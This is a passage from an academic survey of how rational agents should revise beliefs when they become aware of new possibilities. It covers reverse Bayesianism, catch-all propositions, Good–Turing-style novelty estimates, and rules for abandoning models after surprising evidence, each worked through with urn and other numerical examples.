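| Two-parameter rule (θ = 1, α = 0.5) | 18.2% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| Good–Turing | 0% | 9.1% | 100% |

*Estimated chance that the next ball is a new color. The first two rows use Zabell's version of De Morgan's rule.*

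The estimate can also be wrong because of how people collect and sort the sample. If birds arrive in pairs, few species appear exactly once, and the estimate is too low. Misspelled names make it too high, because each misspelling looks like a rare species. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, since someone who distinguishes crimson from scarlet will find more colors that appear only once than someone who calls both red.

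The formula avoids the flaw in Kaplan and Garrick's evidence. If nine of the 12 accidents in the reactor example were each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 9/12, or 75%. Twelve accidents is a small sample, but the figure is much more useful than a count that is always zero. There is no sample to count for disasters that have never happened.

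None of these rules can predict what the new kind will be. They use only the sizes of the groups, which would be the same if the yellow ball had been purple or had exploded. They give one probability for everything new, without dividing it among particular colors. Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk by its scenario, probability and damage, and these rules supply only the probability.

### Betting on novelty

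Schipper (2022) argues in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* that the probability an agent assigns to something she can't describe can show up in her bets. She can't bet by name on an object she has never heard of, but she can bet that the next draw will be something new, or that it will match the first. This answers an objection an economist might raise, that such a probability has no practical meaning.

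Schipper assumes that she maximizes expected utility and then imposes four conditions on her choices:

1. She values bets on two patterns equally if their groups have the same sizes.
2. She rules out no pattern in advance.
3. How much she values a bet on an object she has already seen depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of draws.
4. How much she values a bet on something new depends only on how many different objects have come up and on the number of draws.

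He proves that she meets these conditions exactly when her beliefs follow a rule with two parameters, which Jim Pitman and Zabell developed in the 1990s. After T draws that have produced k different objects,

chance of a new object = (αk + θ)/(T + θ)

chance of an object seen n times = (n − α)/(T + θ)

The parameter α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the formula is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no known kinds. The higher α is, the more strongly each new kind counts as evidence that there are others to find. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance of a new color after six red balls and four black is 2/11, or 18%. It rises to 21% if the next ball is yellow, a new color, but falls to 17% if it is red.

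An observer can work out both parameters from the agent's choices. When α is 0, one bet is enough. Suppose an agent who cares only about expected money has drawn one object and can bet on the second, winning $1 if it is new. If the smallest sure amount she would accept instead of the bet is 50 cents, θ is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. If it is 80 cents, θ is 4. An agent can also predict how many kinds she will discover. With De Morgan's rule and no known kinds, she should expect about 2.9 kinds in ten draws and 5.2 in a hundred.

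Schipper also proves that beliefs of this form obey reverse Bayesianism, so the ratio of the probability of red to that of black stays the same when yellow appears. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this.

These results depend on the narrow scope of the agent's beliefs. Schipper points out that discoveries don't overturn those beliefs, because they concern only whether something new will appear, not what it will be like. The agent also knows from the start that she is drawing objects and will keep drawing them in the same way. The rule doesn't cover a telephone ringing inside the urn, which is not a draw, or a yellow ball that makes her suspect somebody has tampered with the urn.

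### Whether a catch-all is always on the list

Many philosophers who study new possibilities regard the catch-all as defective and think Bayesians should do without it, even if that means changing the theory. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the catch-all is legitimate and that standard Bayesians are committed to it anyway. Her main example is a person with a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or a poetry collection and has never heard of short stories.

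On the standard account, an agent who has a credence in a proposition also has one in its negation. The recipient has a credence in "it is a novel or poems", so she must also have one in "it is neither". This second proposition is a catch-all, and she has a credence in it even if she never learns about short stories. People don't usually find such propositions mysterious. Someone who thinks it might rain also thinks it might not, and "not rain" covers many kinds of weather that she hasn't distinguished.

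De Canson's opponents argue that nobody knows the content of a catch-all, so nobody can relate it to the evidence or give it a sensible probability. She replies that people can know useful things about a proposition without knowing its details. For example, if the recipient's friend loves experimental literature, the book is probably something stranger than a novel or poems. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to believe that nobody has proposed the true one yet.

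She adds that the supposed defects aren't unique to catch-alls. A layperson who hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are two candidates for a fundamental theory of physics understands neither any better than "some other theory". Someone who knows exactly what novels and poems are may have no idea which her friend is more likely to give. If Bayesians refused to work with any proposition whose probability is hard to judge, they would have to abandon many of the questions they care about.

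De Canson is right that ignorance of the details doesn't prevent a reasonable prior, but her examples help less with the likelihood. If the parcel turns out to be unusually heavy, the recipient can estimate how often novels and poetry books weigh that much, but she can't infer from her friend's taste how heavy an unfamiliar kind of book would be. The physicist faces the same difficulty with the particle decay. Agents can support a catch-all with evidence about how often lists turn out to be incomplete, but they usually can't assess it using evidence about the subject itself.

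Romanovskiy takes a middle position, that an agent may include a catch-all ("none of these") but doesn't have to. He considers an argument from the philosopher Michael Strevens that people who leave it out are committed to terrible bets. If someone's credences in the listed possibilities add up to 1, she should be willing to stake everything she owns, for no gain, on one of them being true. Romanovskiy answers that offering her the bet makes her think of "none of these", and she can then refuse it. He concludes that the argument shows only that she needs a catch-all once the thought has occurred to her. De Canson could reply that the negation of the listed possibilities was available to her all along. They disagree partly about what a list is for, since Romanovskiy wants it to reflect what a person is actually considering, while de Canson's standard Bayesian wants it to cover everything that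 could be true.

If de Canson is right, a recipient who learns about short stories splits "neither a novel nor poems" into "short stories" and "something else still". The recipient keeps every earlier proposition, and the list covers no more than before. Someone who learns that poems can be in verse or prose divides "poems" in the same way. De Canson therefore describes awareness growth as an increase in discernment. Steele and Stefánsson, who prefer to let the whole space of possibilities expand, concede that de Canson's picture is "far more elegant" than their own.

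On this view, yellow was already part of the catch-all "neither red nor black" at the urn, but the person's credence in that catch-all was 0, so splitting it cannot give yellow a positive credence. Splitting helps her only if she gave the catch-all a positive credence beforehand, and even then she has to decide how much of it yellow should get.

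## Adding a new possibility and redistributing belief

If the person at the urn gives yellow any credence, she must take it from her 0.6 for red and 0.4 for black. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed the best-known rule for dividing the loss, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If she gives yellow 0.1, she splits the other 0.9 between red and black in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so red gets 0.54 and black 0.36.

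### The rule and the choices behind it

Write p for her old probabilities and p* for her new ones. For any two possibilities s and t that had positive probability before the discovery,

p*(s) / p*(t) = p(s) / p(t)

If she gives the new possibilities a total probability of δ, she multiplies every old probability by 1 − δ. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it reverses conditioning, which deletes possibilities and scales up the rest. If she conditioned her new credences on "the next ball is not yellow", she would get back her old 0.6 and 0.4.

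Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They define a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have in it. With two acts and two consequences there are four conceivable states, and discovering a third consequence makes nine. They assume that the agent chooses as if she maximizes expected utility, both before and after a discovery. Her preferences are complete and transitive, they do not jump when the odds change slightly, and mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse her ranking of them. She prefers a better prize in any state she thinks possible, and she is not indifferent among all options.

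A further assumption, awareness consistency, connects the two stages. If two acts have the same result as each other in every newly discovered state, her preference between them must stay as it was. (Karni and Vierø also assumed that a discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries over the old prizes, but Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that this assumption is redundant.)

Suppose the person at the urn cares only about expected money. Before the yellow ball, a bet paying $4 on red and a bet paying $6 on black were each worth $2.40 to her, so she was indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything on yellow, so awareness consistency requires her to stay indifferent. This means 4 × p*(red) = 6 × p*(black), so the ratio of red to black is still 3 to 2. Anyone who rejects the rule has to explain why a yellow ball should make her prefer one of these bets to the other.

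The discovery may be a consequence, like the yellow ball, or an act, like the self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction that Fermi produced in 1942. It may also be a link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes bred there and carried yellow fever. Karni and Vierø's theory lists every combination of known acts and known consequences, so such a link is already on the list, with probability zero. Their rule lets that probability rise, which conditioning cannot do. But the doctors had apparently never thought of the link, so they could hardly have judged it impossible. The theory therefore treats some outcomes that an agent never considered as ones the agent ruled out.

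### Adding an outcome and splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone deciding whether to go to her local cinema. As far as she knows, the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to her that the film could also be a drama, her list of possible outcomes gains new ones that are incompatible with the old ones. Philosophers call this expansion. If it occurs to her instead that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, each old outcome splits in two. Philosophers call this refinement.

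Under the ratio rule, an expansion shrinks all the old credences by the same factor. A refinement adds nothing outside the old list, so the agent keeps the total for each old possibility and only divides it among any finer ones. If the person at the urn had noticed that some red balls were crimson and others scarlet, she might have divided her 0.6 credence in red into 0.35 and 0.25, but her credence in black would have stayed at 0.4.

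If an agent's list includes a catch-all, adding a new possibility may take no probability from the other entries. On the view that de Canson defends in *On Algebra Relativisation*, drama was already part of "some other genre" on the filmgoer's list, unless the filmgoer believed that no other genre could exist. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives the example of someone who expects red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and a new color with 1/4. When a green ball turns up, she can divide the last quarter between green and colors still unseen, and leave the probabilities of red and blue unchanged. Leaving them unchanged is a stronger condition than keeping their ratio, and Karni and Vierø do not require it.

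### How much the newcomer gets

The rule does not determine how much credence yellow gets. Credences of 0.594, 0.396 and 0.01 satisfy it, and so do 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The memory system Nous also follows the rule, and its designer chose the new possibility's share in advance.

A second gap appears when the agent has several acts to consider, because one discovery can then create several new states. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill this gap by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. An earlier draft, *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), applies the idea to a safety regulator. Suppose she oversees a company with two activities. She believes the first is safe and the second causes harm with probability 0.2. Then she discovers that the first can cause the same harm, with probability 0.1.

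| State | Before | Ratio rule alone | With act independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither activity causes harm | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Only the second does | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only the first does | 0 | shares 0.1 with the row below | 0.08 |
| Both do | 0 | shares 0.1 with the row above | 0.02 |

With independence, the second activity is as risky as before, since 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. Without independence, the regulator knows only that the risk is between 0.18 and 0.28. This affects the safety standard she sets. Suppose the harm costs 1 unit, and a level of care x costs x² and reduces the expected harm by the fraction x. The total cost is then lowest when x is half the probability of harm. With independence, the standard for the second activity stays at 0.10, but without it the regulator knows only that the standard should be between 0.09 and 0.14.

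Assuming independence is reasonable for some pairs of activities. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases the agent needs to know how strongly the results are correlated, and Chakravarty and colleagues derive the formulas that use this correlation.

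They assume throughout that the regulator learns the 0.1 along with the discovery, so act independence determines only how she divides it. Act independence doesn't help in the urn example, because there is only one act, drawing a ball, and yellow is the only new state. The person still has to determine yellow's share some other way.

### Discoveries that remove old possibilities

Karni and Vierø at first assumed that any possibility with a positive probability would still have one after a new possibility was added. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption in a second paper called *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their example is an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month, and he thinks that with it he has a 50% chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the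 drug is highly addictive. If he took it, rehabilitation would keep him from competing next month, and he might never compete again. The discovery adds "never" to his list of possibilities and reduces the probability of "next month" to zero.

The revised rule preserves ratios only among possibilities that have positive probability both before and after the discovery. For the athlete, the only such possibility is that he takes the drug and is ready next year, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule does not constrain him.

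He could reach the same beliefs by first adding "never" and then ruling out "next month" by conditioning. The order matters only if he has to decide between the two steps, when he might still take the drug in the hope of an early return. Karni and colleagues suggest asking people for their odds immediately after a discovery and again later to find out which way they update.

They defend the revised rule by arguing that evidence can falsify or support a hypothesis but never prove it. They infer that a discovery can reasonably reduce a possibility's probability to zero and otherwise leave the relative probabilities alone. This does not follow, because evidence that falsifies nothing can still favor one hypothesis over another, and ordinary conditioning then changes the ratio of their probabilities.

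Restricting the ratio rule to possibilities that the agent still allows is useful in game theory. In Francetich and Schipper's *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one party offers contracts to another, who can make her aware of things she had not thought of and may do so for his own advantage. She learns something about him from his choice to disclose them. The paper therefore applies the ratio rule only to the types of person that she cannot rule out given what he has revealed.

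Even in its original form, the rule is hard to test by watching ordinary choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, prove that discovering a new consequence can reverse an agent's preferences among her available actions in any way without contradicting the theory, even if the observer knows how she ranks the consequences. A milder version of the athlete's discovery shows why. Suppose he learns that the drug might end his career but still thinks it could get him ready next month. Whether he still wants it depends on how probable he now thinks it is that he will never compete again, and the theory does not fix that probability. Schipper replies that the comment challenges how Karni and Vierø construct states, not the ratio rule itself. A choice between a bet on red and a bet on black would still test the rule, and experimenters have tested it in the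 laboratory.

### New possibilities as evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is wrong in general, because a new possibility can itself be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had never considered. This new possibility makes an affair less credible relative to friendship.

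For example, suppose that before you saw anything, you gave an affair a 5% chance and friendship 95%, and thought an affair would lead to such a secret visit half the time and friendship only once in a thousand times. Conditioning on the visit raises your credence in an affair to about 96%. If you had allowed for surprise parties and put the chance of a secret visit between friends at one in 20, the same calculation would have given about 34%. When you think of surprise parties only after the visit, you have seen nothing new, but the visit now has an innocent explanation.

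This example doesn't refute Karni and Vierø's version of the rule, because their version applies only to the most specific entries on the list. If "friends planning a party" becomes a separate entry, then "affair" and "friends, for some other reason" can keep their old probability ratio while the total probability that they are friends rises. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right for these specific entries. They argue against a broader version that covers any two incompatible simple propositions, such as "they are friends" and "they are having an affair".

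Steele and Stefánsson's example from physics is less convincing. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, and Einstein's theory later changed their relative confidence in two hypotheses: that the measured speed of light is the same for every observer, and that it depends on how fast the observer is moving. But Steele and Stefánsson attribute the change to physicists becoming aware of the theory and then accepting it. The evidence and argument involved in accepting it could have caused the change on their own.

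The cinema example is a stronger objection to the rule because it involves a refinement, so it also counts against the narrow version. When the filmgoer realizes that the dialogue might be easy or hard, she also thinks that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and has probably chosen something easy. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers. Suppose that she initially gave thriller and comedy 0.5 each, that she now gives easy dialogue 0.8, and that she expects a thriller with probability 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas the rule would have kept it at 0.5.

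A defender of the rule can object that the agent knew about the owner all along and should already have expected a thriller, so she is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she knew most of what the inference required, but it had not occurred to her that a film could be difficult because of its language. Their answer seems right, because if every inference that a new idea makes possible counted as a correction of past carelessness, the rule could never fail, but it would apply only to ideas with no bearing on what the agent already believed.

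Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires only that her new credences, conditional on one of the old possibilities being true, equal her old credences. In a refinement, one of the old possibilities is certain to be true, so adding this condition changes nothing and the cinema example counts against the weaker principle too. They leave open whether it holds for expansions.

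### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, challenges the rule with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 each to the singer being the landlord and being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realize that there might be another tenant.

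If every old ratio has to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets zero probability. Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions does not help. The landlord must then remain as probable as "a tenant", so both stay at 0.5, and as probable as Bob, so Bob also stays at 0.5 and the other tenant still gets zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let "a tenant" become more probable.

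In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "lion" 0.5 as well. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The sensible response is to keep heads and tails equally likely and lower the probability of "lion".

| | Old credences | New credences, if the newcomer gets 0.1 | Pair that stays level |
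|---|---|---|---|
| Who is singing | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.45, Bob 0.45, other tenant 0.1 | Landlord and Bob |
| How the coin lands | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads and tails |

The old credences have the same structure in both cases, but different ratios should stay the same. In an earlier manuscript, Steele and Stefánsson proposed limiting the rule to pairs of propositions on which the discovery has no evidential bearing. This works for the singer but not for the coin. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and lion, so by their definition it is irrelevant to that pair, and the credence in heads has to fall along with the credence in lion.

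A defender of the narrow version could correctly reply that the rule works for both cases once the agent knows that the singer is a case of expansion and the coin a case of refinement. But she can't tell this from her old credences, because "tails" and "lion" were equivalent as far as she knew, and so were "a tenant" and "Bob". She has to use other knowledge, in this case that a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever its engraving.

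Mahtani thinks the missing element is an attitude you already had, unconsciously, toward the possibility you had not considered. If you heard the singer shout that she and Bob are both tenants, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and his landlord were close friends who had never mentioned anyone else. Mahtani argues that only a difference in your earlier attitudes can explain the difference in surprise. But those attitudes need not have been about another tenant, since you could have worked out how plausible one was after hearing the shout, from what you knew about the flat. Mahtani also does not extend the account to radically new concepts, so it may not cover outcomes that are unlisted in the strict sense.

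### Ratios first, learning second

Defenders also reply that the counterexamples treat two events as one. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves every ratio the same. She then learns something, and ordinary updating changes the ratios.

In the singer example, this fails if the other tenant starts at zero, because conditioning can never raise a credence from zero. If the new possibility starts above zero, the problem is in the second step. With Stonehenge at 0.1, the first step leaves heads and lion at 0.45 each. Heads then has to go back up to 0.5, but you have not learned anything that would raise it. Steele and Stefánsson make the same objection about the cinema example. The supposed second step would be a change of mind prompted by no experience and invented to save the rule.

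The reply works better when an observation does accompany the new idea, as in the urn example. Suppose again that the urn is either two-thirds or one-third red, and that after ten draws the person favors the redder urn by 4 to 1. She then draws a yellow ball, realizes that urns can contain yellow, and guesses that yellow makes up 5% of the redder urn and 20% of the other, with red and black dividing the rest in the same proportions as before. She keeps her 4 to 1 odds when she adds this possibility. Conditioning on the yellow ball, which was four times as likely to come from the less red urn, then changes the odds to even.

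Yet she would have reached a different answer if she had known about yellow from the start. Ten draws without a yellow ball would happen about 60% of the time with the redder urn and 11% of the time with the other. Those draws would have favored the redder urn by about 22 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the yellow ball would then have reduced the ratio to about 5.6 to 1. If she keeps the old ratio, she ignores the absence of yellow in her earlier draws, which she could not have recognized as evidence at the time. She would do better to go back to her starting credences, add yellow there, and condition on all 11 draws.

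### Whether any norm links the two sets of credences

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, doubts that rationality requires a fixed connection between old and new credences. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give credence 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give all four positions 1/4, since you would have done so if you had known of them at the outset. Your credence in "liberal" would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, contrary to the rule for refinements. One could object that ordoliberalism, as a subcategory, shouldn't count as much as centrism. Pettigrew answers that whether a view is treated as a category or a subcategory depends partly on political maneuvering, so it is no guide to how many people hold the view.

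This example depends on dividing credence equally among whatever positions one can name, which is doubtful. Someone who learned of ten varieties of liberal would raise their credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 10/12, or about 83%, without learning anything about Jan. Pettigrew also makes a more general argument, asking what philosophers' defenses of conditioning imply when an agent becomes aware of something without learning any new evidence. He considers three types of defense, each with a practical version about the payoffs of decisions and an epistemic version about qualities such as accuracy.

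| Argument for conditioning | What it requires when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| Plan to update in the way your old credences expect to work out best | Nothing |
| Avoid plans that leave you worse off however things turn out | Your old credences must be a weighted average of the new ones you might adopt |
| Adopt the new credences that your old ones rate most highly | Keep the old credences in a refinement; nothing in an expansion |

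The first argument gives no result because the agent's old possibilities don't specify how her awareness will grow, so she cannot calculate what to expect from a plan. The second rules out very little. Suppose you are evenly split on whether Jan is on the left or the right. You could plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you learned to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learned to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. The two average out to 1/2, so the plan passes even though it makes no sense. Only the third argument has any force, and it doesn't apply to expansions because the old credences in those cases never covered all the possibilities.

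Pettigrew adds that even the third argument works only if the agent still trusts her old credences when she uses them to judge the new ones. Awareness growth often undermines that trust. Suppose you give credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You will then pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each possibility, that return £3 if they win. If those are the only possibilities, you break even. Once you realize that Jan might be a leftist, you can see that the same bets might lose you £3 and can never gain you anything. That is a reason to change your credences about Jan, but not your credences about unrelated matters, such as how many white rhinos survive.

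On this view, whether an agent keeps trusting her old credences depends on her psychology, not on any norm. Pettigrew thinks people tend to lose that trust when they see that they would now believe something different if they had known of the new possibility from the start. The person with the two possible urns is in that position. She can start again, but her new credences still have to fit the balls she has drawn. Philosophers who hold that a body of evidence allows only one rational set of credences would go further and say that she never needed a rule linking old credences to new ones.

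### Doubts about the old credences

Schipper tries to build such a loss of trust into the rule. In his version, the agent has credences about which first-order belief to adopt, and acts on the belief she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she applies reverse Bayesianism to each candidate belief and to her credences about them, then adopts the belief she now trusts most. He adapts the idea from Ortoleva's 2012 model of how people replace a belief after unexpected news discredits it.

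Following the ratio rule can look like violating it. Suppose someone has 90% confidence that red and black balls are equally likely and 10% confidence that red has a probability of 2/3. She acts on the first belief. Then it occurs to her that the balls might be glossy or matte. The first belief is compatible with many ways of dividing red and black by finish. If she considers ten of them and trusts them equally, each gets 9%. She considers only one way for the second belief, so it keeps the full 10% and becomes the one she acts on. Her working credence in red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she followed the rule at every step.

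Schipper shows that this can happen no matter how small her doubt about the original belief was, if she considers enough ways of dividing it. The jump occurs because she adopts only the candidate she is most confident in. If she averaged over all the candidates, weighted by her confidence in each, her credence in red would be about 0.52 both before and after the division. The jump also depends on how many versions she divides the first belief into. With eight instead of ten, each would have had a little over 11%, and she would have kept treating red and black as equally likely.

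## Abandoning a model that cannot explain the evidence

Under reverse Bayesianism, an agent assigns some probability to a new possibility and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. She has little reason to keep those ratios if the surprise discredits the reasoning behind them. She may then need a new model, a new account of what produces the outcomes and how probable each one is. The clearest case is inexplicable evidence, an observation that has probability zero under every model she currently believes possible. She cannot condition on it, so economists have looked for other rules for moving from the failed model to a new one.

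### Beliefs held in reserve

A conditional probability system supplies beliefs even after an event of probability zero. Instead of one set of credences over models, it contains a separate set for every group of models that the evidence might leave standing. Write μ_F(G) for the credence in group G when the evidence has left only the models in F. The system has to meet two conditions:

- μ_F(F) = 1, so the surviving models share all the credence.
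- If G is part of F′ and F′ is part of F, then μ_F(G) = μ_F′(G) × μ_F(F′).

The second condition is ordinary conditioning when μ_F(F′) is above zero. When μ_F(F′) is zero, both sides are zero whatever μ_F′(G) is, so the earlier credences don't constrain the later ones, and the system has to list the later ones separately. Treating conditional probability as basic, as Hájek prefers, leads to the same kind of structure.

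Suppose the person at the urn has three models. In the first, every ball is red or black. In the second, 10% are yellow, and in the third, 60% are. She is certain of the first, but she also has reserve credences of 0.8 in the second and 0.2 in the third, to use if the first is ruled out. When she draws a yellow ball, she drops the first model and conditions as usual, starting from the reserve credences. Multiplying each by the probability of yellow gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. After normalizing, her new credences are 0.4 in the second model and 0.6 in the third.

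### The governor and the tribe

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give such systems to agents who act on their beliefs about cause and effect. A causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how they depend on one another. An agent acts by fixing the value of a variable, observes some of the others, and drops any model that could not have produced what she saw.

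The first example is a story about a British governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, many snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In the formal version, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. The governor believes a bounty leads people to hunt snakes, which lowers the population from 1 to 0, and his model ignores breeding. He loses 2 units of utility for each unit of snakes, plus 1 if he pays the bounty.

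| | Snakes he expects | Snakes he gets | Utility he expects | Utility he gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| No bounty | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

He chooses the bounty because he prefers −1 to −2. His equations contain no chance element, so his model rules out a population of 2 and cannot explain the evidence. Halpern and colleagues give him a system in which the true model comes next, so he adopts it and withdraws the bounty. If a different model had come next, he might have moved to another wrong one. Bramley and colleagues argued in 2017 that people keep a single causal hypothesis and revise it by small changes, which would make moving directly to the true model less likely.

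In the second example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect 9 units of utility if they perform the ritual and none if they don't. The sun rises every morning, as their model predicts. A sunrise without the ritual would be as inexplicable to them as the extra snakes were to the governor, but they never skip the ritual, so they never see one. Because they are certain of their model, they see no value in testing it.

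The tribe is in a steady state, meaning that its action is the best one given its beliefs, and the results of that action do not change those beliefs. The governor also reaches a steady state once he has withdrawn the bounty.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent's beliefs and actions always settle into a steady state if the environment contains no randomness, her system covers the true model, and she always breaks ties between equally good actions the same way. Without randomness, she changes her beliefs only when an observation rules out a model she had considered possible. There are finitely many models, so this can happen only finitely many times. The theorem does not guarantee that she discovers the truth, since the tribe meets all three conditions and is wrong from the first day.

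### Switching between two wrong models

Randomness can keep an agent from ever settling. In the third example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as pulling a right or a left lever. Each lever actually wins half the time, but she considers only two models. In one, the right lever wins 75% of the time and the left 50%. In the other, these figures are reversed.

Suppose she favors the right lever. Each win multiplies the odds in favor of the right-lever model by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so a win and a loss together multiply them by 0.75. Ten wins in twenty pulls would turn even odds into about 18 to 1 against the model, so she changes levers well before that. The same thing then happens with the left lever, and she keeps switching back and forth forever.

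She never turns to her reserve, because both models allow a win or a loss on any pull. Only the overall record is strong evidence against them. Suppose she has pulled each lever 100 times and won 50 times on each. Under both models, she should have won about 75 times on one of the levers, and the chance of winning 50 times or fewer on that lever is below one in ten million.

### Ortoleva's rule

An agent could also abandon a model when the evidence is merely very improbable. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010; journal version 2012) gives a rule for this. In its example, an investor uses an economic model that gave a financial crisis a tiny probability. When the crisis comes, she may decide that the model was wrong instead of just updating within it. Ortoleva wanted to account for evidence that people overreact to dramatic news, and to cover events of probability zero.

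The agent has a weight for each model and a threshold ε, which is at least 0 and less than 1. She proceeds as follows:

1. She adopts the model with the highest weight and acts as if it were true.
2. If that model gave the new information a probability above ε, she keeps the model and conditions on the information.
3. If the probability was ε or less, she returns to her original weights and multiplies each by the probability that its model gave to the information. She adopts the model with the highest product and conditions it on the information.

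Suppose she gives the three urn models weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Model | Weight | Probability of yellow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No yellow balls | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% yellow | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 60% yellow | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

Under Ortoleva's rule, she switches entirely to the third model, even though it began with the lowest weight, and expects the next ball to be yellow with probability 0.6. The conditional probability system above had the same 4 to 1 ratio between the second and third models, but it left her with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in them. Averaging over both, she would have expected yellow with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4.

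With the threshold ε at 0, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian except after events of probability zero. A higher threshold can change her behavior after other events too. Suppose the first model had given yellow a probability of 0.01. With ε at 0, she would have kept that model. With ε at 0.05, she would have compared products of 0.009, 0.008 and 0.012 and switched to the third model. If the first model had given yellow a probability of 0.02, she would still have rejected it, but then chosen it again because its product, 0.018, would have been the largest.

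The threshold is a crude test, because any detailed record is improbable. If an urn is 60% red and 40% black, the chance of drawing six reds and four blacks in one particular order is about 0.0012. An agent with a threshold of 0.01 who learned the whole order at once would reject a good model. This would do no harm here, because she would return to the model after finding it the best in the comparison, but she can correct the mistake this way only if she has other models to compare.

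Ortoleva shows that the rule follows from standard assumptions about choice and one new axiom, which forbids circular beliefs. Suppose someone would be sure a ball is yellow after learning it is yellow or green, sure it is blue after learning it is yellow or blue, and sure it is green after learning it is blue or green. The axiom rules out this pattern, which no fixed ranking of the colors could produce.

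Dropping a model that gave the evidence a positive probability violates Bayes' rule, and a bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose the first model gives yellow a probability of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05. Before the draw, the agent would sell the bookmaker a bet for 1 cent that pays $1 if the second ball is yellow. The bet is cancelled if the first ball is not yellow. If the first ball is yellow, she switches to the third model and will pay 60 cents to buy the bet back, losing 59 cents. Before the draw, the bookmaker also sells her a bet that pays 59 cents if the first ball is yellow, at her own fair price of 0.59 cents. With both bets, she loses 0.59 cents whether or not the first ball is yellow.

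The sure loss is small because she thought the triggering event improbable. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that someone who rarely abandons models is open only to small sure losses. The loss may be worth accepting, since Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some ways of breaking Bayes' rule can work better than following it when all the models are wrong.

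### Evidence that arrives with a new distinction

Sometimes an agent learns of a possibility and gets evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who knows he has disease A, B or C and assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient cannot condition on "A, B or the first variant of C", because he had not assigned it a probability.

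Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, has two steps. The patient first extends his old credences to the new distinction without changing their totals, for example by giving each variant of C 1/8. He then conditions in the usual way, ruling out the second variant. This leaves a total credence of 7/8, so his new credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C.

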